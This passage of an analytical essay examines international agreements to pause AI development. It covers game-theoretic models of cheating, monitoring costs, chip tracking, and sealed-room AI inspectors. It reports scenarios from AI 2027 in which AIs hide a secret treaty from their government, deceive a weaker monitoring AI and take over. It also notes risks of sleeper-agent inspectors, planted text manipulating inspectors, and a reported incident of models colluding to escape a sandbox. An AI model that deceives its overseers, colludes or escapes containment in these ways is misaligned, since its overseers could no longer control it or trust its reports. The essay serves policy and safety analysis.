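| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither government would think the agreement worthwhile.

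Deterrence in this example is surprisingly weak. At the start, the required monitoring has only a 32% chance of exposing a breakout in time, so a government that tried one would succeed 68% of the time. A government refrains only because trying is worth no more to it than the pause. Leaders who distrust a rival might not accept those odds. To give inspectors an even chance of catching a breakout in time, each country would have to give up 1.56 at the start, slightly more than it gains from the whole agreement.

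### What would lengthen or shorten the pause

The date moves a long way when the assumptions change. Each row of the next table changes the main example in one respect.

| Change to the example | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
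| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader, but no diffusion | It cannot start |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | Month 12.4 |

With monitoring at half the cost, the limit is 31.8 months because the pause is planned to last 36 months. After 31.8 months, a cheat could not catch up before the leader is due to restart.

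A completed pause becomes safer if the follower commits to doing as much safety research as the leader and inspectors can confirm this. Gan's simulation suggests that the risk would fall by about a third, so he lowers the chance of catastrophe under a pause from 10% to 6.8%. This raises the payoff C from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more valuable. The countries then need a window of only 5.44 months.

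Near-equal rivals are harder to restrain. A follower that is six months behind but has the leader's computing power catches up in 4.4 months through its own research alone, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the two could start an agreement, but by Gan's formulas it would last only about five months.

Plan A would have companies publish their research so that others can catch up. This removes some of the reasons to race, but it also produces near-equal rivals, for whom the pause is shortest in Gan's model. Cheap inspection could make up for this. Kokotajlo's team estimates that monitoring devices would cost a few billion dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Gan assumes a far higher cost, with enough monitoring using up more than half of the gain from cooperation on the first day. Neither figure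 comes from experience, because no country has yet tried to monitor another's AI in this way.

### How far to trust the nineteen months

Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the result is sensitive to the stakes. When he uses the risks from his simulation, where racing brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater win than restart the race, so its threat to restart deters nobody. If full-speed development is much safer, with a 25% chance of catastrophe, a pause is worth too little to justify the monitoring, and the agreement fails almost immediately.

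The window also shrinks only because computing power grows. If a treaty froze each country's stock of chips, a follower that began cheating in the second year would need as long to catch up as one that began on the first day. But a freeze would rule out the new data centres that Plan A relies on for economic growth, and the team expects that growth to help sustain the deal.

Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when an agreement can hold, so the model shows when governments could keep a pause, but it doesn't show whether they would start one.

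In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader during the 36-month pause. But the leader restarts on schedule, overtakes it and is still first to reach AI that surpasses human experts, at month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if it can gain something lasting from a temporary lead. If it can't, T is lower than Gan assumes, and the pause could last longer.

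Expectations could work in the opposite direction. The payoff C assumes that both countries complete the pause. If they knew the pause would become too expensive in month 19, they would value it less from the start, which would make cheating more attractive and could end the agreement earlier. Gan's model leaves this effect out because it considers each review date separately. It also leaves out repeated renewals, which might help governments cooperate.

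### Why one estimate is in months and the other in decades

Gan gives a cheat 12 months or less, while the AI Futures Project gives it more than a decade. Much of the difference comes from how much computing power each assumes a cheat can use. Gan models the cheat as a country's whole AI programme, which keeps receiving new chips. In Plan A, the cheat is a secret project with a small, fixed stock of chips, because inspectors track new ones from the factory.

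The two cheats start with similar strength. The follower in Gan's example does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow, and Plan A's secret project might have about 3% of the computing power a leading laboratory had before the deal. But Gan's follower doubles its computing power every six months, so after two years it has sixteen times as much as it began with.

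Gan's cheating follower also only has to make up a six-month lag, while Plan A's secret project has to get through most of a takeoff, which lasts 18 months at full speed in Gan's model. The next table changes his assumptions one at a time, using his equations for research speed.

| Follower's situation | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Gan's example | 12 months |
| It also learns nothing from the leader | 20 months |
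| It also gets no new chips | 39 months |
| It also has the whole takeoff to complete, instead of a six-month lag | 20 years |

With a thirtieth of the leader's computing power, about twice the 1.7% in Gan's example, the last figure would be about 14 years. So Gan's equations broadly agree with Plan A's estimate when applied to the same kind of cheat. The weakest part of that estimate is probably its assumption about learning, because a secret project could read all the research that Plan A requires companies to publish.

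The decade also applies only to hidden chips. A country that left the deal openly would still have its audited data centres unless someone destroyed them. By Gan's equations, a takeoff that would once have taken 18 months would take about 8 with ten times as much computing power and 3 with a hundred times as much. Breakout under the plan could therefore take more than ten years if a country cheated secretly, but a few months if it withdrew openly, and "AI 2040: Plan A" considers open withdrawal more likely.

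### A sole developer still has to outpace outsiders

Gan's model also applies to a sole developer that fears secret projects or countries outside its agreement. If it moves at speed v while outsiders do their own research at speed a, the gap between them settles towards

(v − a)/δ.

If a sole developer advances at least as fast as outsiders' own research (v ≥ a), outsiders never overtake it. If it advances more slowly, they eventually do, unless it reaches its goal first or suppresses their research.

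The minimum speed can be low. In the earlier example, where outsiders owe 80% of their progress to diffusion, their own research runs at a fifth of the leader's original speed. A sole developer could slow to that speed without ever losing its lead, but the lead would shrink until the developer had no time to stop and examine a worrying result. At two-fifths of its original speed, it would keep a large enough lead to stop for about five months.

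Gan simulates how this pressure could affect a leading country whose laboratories all follow a common rule, much as if they had merged. With no foreign rival, the country would choose to spend 0.06% of its computing power on making AI more capable. If a foreign follower were racing, that share would let the follower overtake it after about 14 months. The share that minimises the risk of catastrophe while keeping the lead is 2.5%, about forty times as much, so the country would still be racing even if its laboratories acted as one.

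To go slower, it would have to hold the outsiders back. The next table shows how long it could stop completely if it started with a six-month lead.

| Outsiders' own research | Diffusion continues | Diffusion falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 12 months | 25 months |
| A tenth of full speed | 28 months | 10 years |

Cutting the outsiders' research by 90% only slightly more than doubles the time they need to catch up, because they keep learning from what the developer has already done. To gain years, the developer must also keep its discoveries secret, which conflicts with the openness that Kokotajlo wants. A joint laboratory that included both the United States and China would face weaker outsiders, but its secrets could leak through more members.

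Any such ban would also have to stop outsiders from adding chips. If their computing power doubled every six months, their research would run twice as fast after a year. A sole developer that had chosen to move at twice their original speed would by then be no faster than them, and would have to speed up or tighten the ban.

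## Using AI to verify and enforce limits on AI

Any ban on secret AI projects requires monitoring chips and research, and AI systems might do much of that work. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in April 2025, takes this idea further. In both endings, the United States and China stop racing by jointly building an AI to enforce the peace.

### A treaty that runs on its own chips

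In the ending where the leading American company slows down to make its AI safer, each country has a vastly superhuman AI by mid-2028. The American AI is loyal to its owners, but the Chinese one secretly is not. The two AIs negotiate a treaty and design a third AI, Consensus-1, which upholds that treaty over any later order or attempt to retrain it. Both countries then replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1.

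Once most machines on both sides enforce the treaty, neither government has to trust the other's promises. Nobody has to find every hidden chip beforehand either, because Consensus-1 would search each country for secret data centres.

The changeover takes several months, and a government might back out partway. AI Futures Project points out that if 30% of the chips on both sides are new, a government that breaks the treaty has to fight that 30% of its own machines and all of its rival's. To see how much protection this gives, suppose strength depends only on the number of chips, and the stronger country has R times as many as the weaker one. When both have replaced a share x, the stronger country has R(1 − x) chips on its side and faces Rx + 1. It can no longer win once

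x > (R − 1)/(2R).

A country with twice as many chips as its rival loses its advantage at 25%, and one with ten times as many loses it at 45%. Any advantage, however large, is gone by 50%. Until the stronger country loses its advantage, the weaker one depends on its restraint, as it did without a treaty.

The scheme requires superintelligence to exist already, so it cannot enforce a cap meant to prevent it. It also works only if people know how to make such an AI obey a written text and each country can check what the two AIs have built. In the ending without a slowdown, neither country's AI is loyal, and Consensus-1 serves the AIs that designed it. It kills nearly everyone in 2030.

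Even the happier ending goes badly for the Chinese government. The American and Chinese AIs agree to a secret treaty alongside the public one. The American AI reports it to the White House, but the Chinese AI conceals it from Beijing. Around 2030, China's own AI systems help overthrow its government. A government that expected this would not sign the public treaty, and reading the text would not let it rule this out.

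AI Futures Project recommends neither ending. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* objects that the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". A more modest plan would have AI systems check whether countries are complying and leave the response to governments.

### Why inspection exposes secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that arms control is rare mainly because transparency conflicts with security. Inspectors have to see enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that an enemy could use what they learn against it. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, rivals keep arming even though a deal would leave each of them better off. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. In 1946, for example, the Soviets feared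 that inspectors' findings would guide an American attack.

AI makes the conflict sharper because the secret can itself be the weapon. An inspector can count missiles without acquiring one, but an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model, and one who reads the training code has learned how to build the next one.

Plan A would avoid the conflict by having AI companies give up secrecy. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, an evaluator at METR writes that if outsiders could see all AI research, checking compliance with most rules would be almost trivial. But companies would lose enormously valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

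The post also describes how little evaluators can see now. For a recent report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance, and for months only a few of its staff could discuss all the answers. In one exercise, only one METR employee knew what was going on, and he hid it from his manager for three weeks. The companies had volunteered to take part, and rival governments would presumably share less.

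### A sealed room and a one-word answer

An AI inspector might get round the conflict because, unlike a human inspector, it can forget everything it has seen. IFP describes a trusted AI that examines secret material, gives the shortest useful answer, and then has its memory wiped. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain how two countries that distrust each other could share the building where this happens. Combining the two ideas, an inspection might go like this, with the "host" as the country under inspection and the "visitor" as its rival:

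1. The two countries agree on a question, such as whether any training run exceeded the cap, and on the AI model that will answer it.
2. The visitor supplies the inspector's chips and guards them in an inner room. The host controls the space around it, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave.
3. The host loads its code, training logs, chip records and model weights. Devices in its data centres supply separate evidence, such as samples of the traffic between chips and readings of power use.
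4. The inspector looks for contradictions. It can repeat parts of a training run and invent new tests as it goes.
5. It releases one word, "compliant" or "violation", and the host makes sure that nothing else gets out.
6. The two countries erase its memory.

The host's main protection is that the inspector's answers are so short. A daily yes or no carries one bit of information. Even if the visitor had rigged the inspector to leak secrets through its answers, a page of text (about 16,000 bits) would take 44 years to send. If the inspector answered a thousand questions a day, the page would take 16 days. At that rate, the 2.5 terabytes of model weights that Chinese spies steal in *AI 2027* would take about 55 million years. A better algorithm may fit on a page, so narrow answers protect weights far better than ideas.

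Each country still has to trust several things:

| What could go wrong | Who suffers | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector hides secrets in its answers | Host | Few and short answers |
| Monitoring devices contain tools for spying or sabotage | Host | Simple shared designs, with random samples taken apart |
| The host supplies false records | Visitor | Comparison with network traffic and power use |
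| The host tampers with the inspector's chips | Visitor | The visitor supplies and guards them |
| Text hidden in the host's files manipulates the inspector | Visitor | Other methods that do not rely on the same AI |
| The violation is at an undeclared site | Visitor | Chip tracking, informers and spies |

The conflict between transparency and security returns as soon as the inspector reports a violation. The visitor has a one-word accusation that it cannot prove to its allies, and the host can say the machine is faulty. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear findings in stages, starting with requests for clarification and moving on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks and a temporary shutdown of the data centre. Each stage would make an innocent host reveal or lose more than the one before.

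### What works so far

Baker and colleagues studied the wider task of checking projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. They found six types of monitoring that could each detect every kind of violation if it worked. The table divides them into three technical methods and three that depend on people.

| Method | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips that sign records of their own work | Which code and data produced a model | Hackers have often broken this kind of chip security |
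| Taps on the traffic between chips | Whether the chips did only the declared work | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Whether the declared records are true | A host may be able to fake records that pass |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Imprecise |
| Following chips from the factory | Whether there are hidden data centres | Older chips are hard to trace |
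| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Any violation | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |

Re-running segments, a method that Yonadav Shavit proposed for AI agreements in 2023, shows how cheap some checks could be. If a share f of the segments in a log is false and inspectors repeat k of them at random, they catch at least one false segment with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1% of the segments in a host's log are false, re-running 300 segments chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. In a run of 100,000 segments, that means repeating 0.3% of the work. But Baker and colleagues warn that a host might invent records that reproduce correctly even though the original run never happened, and researchers have no complete defence against this. Re-running segments also cannot expose a run the host never declared.

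Only the methods that depend on people are close to ready. Baker and colleagues expected that countries could evade the technical ones until research had advanced considerably. In 2026 IFP still considered none of the technology mature, and reported that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people worldwide worked on it. Funding is also short. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", a leading design for secure devices attached to AI chips. According to IFP, a single rack of advanced AI servers can cost over $3 million, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions.

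Chip-level security is the most developed in commercial products. Nvidia and others sell chips that can run an agreed program on encrypted data and sign the result, and AISI has used such features in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But these features were not built to withstand a government that owns the chips. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself after the chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

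If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, chips made after a redesign would supply half of the total within six months and three-quarters within a year, even if no older chips were replaced. A treaty that froze the number of chips would prevent this growth, so it would have to rely on devices added to existing machines. These devices avoid the need for new chips, but precise monitoring might require one per chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

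Less precise monitoring is useful only if dangerous training runs require far more computing than the monitoring could miss. Suppose sensors could miss 5% of the work done by a million H100s. The hidden computing, equivalent to 50,000 chips, would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 11 hours but would need nearly 13 years to reach 10^28. IFP thinks training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, counting gains from every stage. At that rate, a hidden run that began a year later would need only 15 months to match what 10^28 FLOP could achieve today. Baker and colleagues likewise expect external devices to be most useful in the early years of an agreement.

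Some rules may be impossible to verify even with perfect instruments. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that harmless AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work. IFP gives the example of a rule that would allow reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, only for making models safer. Such a rule may be impossible to verify in principle, because the same code can serve harmless or dangerous purposes. Inspectors can check a limit on computing power more easily, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger.

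### Catching a cheat and stopping one

Inspection deters nobody if the other parties would do nothing about a violation. Say that inspectors catch a secret breakout in time with probability d, and that the other parties then respond with probability r. In the notation for the two games, a response leaves the cheat with R, and otherwise it gets T. Cheating does not pay as long as

dr ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

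In Gan's main example, the other parties are certain to respond to a breakout, and inspectors need to catch 32% of breakouts. If the chance of a response is 50%, inspectors need to catch 64%. If it is below 32%, even perfect inspection is not enough. Making an uncertain response automatic could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspection: moving from a 50% chance of a response to certainty has the same effect as doubling the share of breakouts that inspectors catch.

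Hardware could respond automatically when a country openly withdraws from an agreement, which is how the Iran deal ended. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow down unless they regularly receive signed permission to keep working. If each permission lasted 30 days, a country that withdrew would have a month before its data centres became nearly useless. Inspection alone cannot disable data centres, and the chips would do so without the bombing that might be needed under Plan A's scheme for destroyable data centres.

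However, the lock has to withstand tampering by the country it restrains, which has the chips in its possession. A government that expected to leave the agreement could study a few chips for years beforehand, and if it found a way to unlock them all, it could leave without losing the use of them. Whoever held the power to refuse permission could also abuse it in unrelated disputes, as could a country with the power to destroy a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve a shutdown, but if the restrained country is one of them, it can block its own punishment.

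Another proposed option avoids the veto. Each country would issue permissions to its own chips from a few machines that its rivals could monitor. The rivals would learn of a hidden cluster when its chips requested permission, but they could not switch it off and would still have to decide how to respond.

AI systems could enforce a treaty more fully than a chip can, because they could interpret it in situations its drafters had not foreseen. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, provided most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Human institutions drift as their founders die and successors reinterpret the rules. An AI-run institution could store exact copies of its original goals in many places, correct any errors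 in them, and consult copies of the original AIs when a new case was unclear.

A new president could not simply withdraw from such an institution, but the institution would also preserve its founders' mistakes. The planners of 1946 mistakenly believed that they could make reactor fuel useless for bombs, and a permanent, self-enforcing treaty based on that belief would have kept permitting dangerous reactors. Such a treaty could allow amendments by unanimous consent, but then any party that benefited from a mistake could refuse to correct it.

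*AGI and Lock-in* discusses what would be possible after rivals had agreed to hand power to an AI-run institution, but the sole-developer argument concerns rivals who have not agreed. An AI able to run that institution may also be the kind of AI that a cap is meant to prevent.

### Whether a weaker AI can check a stronger one

An AI inspector might need to be nearly as capable as the systems it polices. In the *AI 2027* ending without a slowdown, an AI three generations behind does most of the monitoring because running a better one would cost too much, and the newer AI easily deceives it. If governments have to build an AI near the capability cap to enforce it, they take on some of the risk they wanted to avoid.

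This is less of a problem for limits on computing power. It takes little intelligence to compare a log with a power reading, or a repeated segment with the original. Baker and colleagues designed their detailed methods to work with ordinary software in case AI inspectors were unavailable. The inspector can also spend days on records that took the host an hour to produce. If both sides have kept to a cap so far, neither has an AI better than the best one the cap allows, and the inspector could use that one too.

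The objection is much stronger when the question is whether an AI is safe or loyal. In *AI 2027*, American diplomats suspect that China's AI is deceiving its owners and ask to examine its weights. China refuses, fearing a trick. The Americans then offer tests designed by their own AI, and Chinese officials have older models run them in Chinese data centres. The Chinese AI passes, but the Americans ask whether it sabotaged the tests, since it has been running security in those data centres, and the talks make no progress. An agreement that allowed highly capable AIs only if they were safe would face this problem at every inspection.

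### False alarms and rigged inspectors

Even small error rates could make most accusations false. Suppose AI inspectors check 1,000 data centres a month, wrongly accuse 1% of the innocent ones and miss 10% of real violations. If one site is actually cheating, they will make about eleven accusations a month, each with only an 8% chance of being right. Governments would either ignore the accusations or quarrel over innocent sites.

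A second inspector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If an accusation requires both to agree, the chance that it is correct rises to 89%, but the pair will miss 19% of violations instead of 10%. Two copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second check should use a different model or a different method.

Deliberate sabotage is harder to handle. IFP expects a constant contest between AI inspectors and hosts who plant text in their files to mislead the inspectors. It also warns that AI models can be "sleeper agents", which behave normally until a trigger changes their behavior. China and the United States would each have reason to suspect this of an inspector built by the other. Using one inspector from each country doesn't solve the problem. If both must agree that there was a violation, the host's inspector can block any finding, and if one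 is enough, the visiting country's inspector can always report a violation. A third country's inspector could break ties, but few other countries could build such an AI themselves.

An AI inspector might also pursue its own goals. After OpenAI's models cooperated to escape a sandbox in July 2026, no government could assume that an AI would stay in a sealed room with a rival's most valuable secrets. Simple software would be safer, so a cautious agreement would limit AI to questions that such software could not answer.

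### Whether it would come in time

In *AI 2027*, AIs design Consensus-1, an AI meant to enforce a treaty between the US and China, three months after the US has superintelligence. By October 2028, the new chips made to run it are still a minority. An agreement to prevent superintelligence cannot wait for superintelligent AI to help enforce it. AI inspectors would not need to be that capable, but a company with an AI good enough to investigate a rival's research may already be using it to speed up its own.

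IFP recognises that governments may need an agreement before verification technology is ready. They would then have to rely on intelligence agencies, large-scale inspections or the closure of whole data centres. An early agreement would probably have to be blunter than its supporters would like, but could become more permissive as inspection improved. IFP warns that without better verification, slowing AI development might in practice mean stopping it.

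The one strength of the crude methods is that many people would know about a violation. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper lists 1,254, according to Baker and colleagues. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. A violator would choose its staff for loyalty, so the true chances might be much lower.

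Automation will shrink those teams. Whistleblowers will therefore become less useful at about the time AI inspectors become possible, and there may be a period when neither works well. Baker and colleagues mention the idea of training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could have this training removed, but it would need people to do that, and one of them might report it.

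### One enforcer and many developers

If rival countries did create an AI that could enforce a treaty against any of them, several companies could go on developing AI under its supervision. There would then be no sole developer, but there might still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. A reader's comment on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* calls Consensus-1 an "Earth-ruling superintelligence" and imagines its robot police stopping anyone who takes more than their share of the resources in space.

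That description fits Consensus-1 in the story, which no country could defeat once the changeover was complete. Defenders of the sole-developer argument could fairly say that this concedes half their case, since the rivals would have escaped the race only by creating a power above them all. But that power would only have to enforce the treaty, and would not have to build the most capable AI itself unless the rivals might otherwise overtake it.

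An enforcer that could only withhold permission from chips that exceeded the cap would be less alarming and probably not a singleton, but it would also be weaker. A country that made its own chips without the lock could ignore the enforcer, and the other countries would have to decide for themselves whether to use force.
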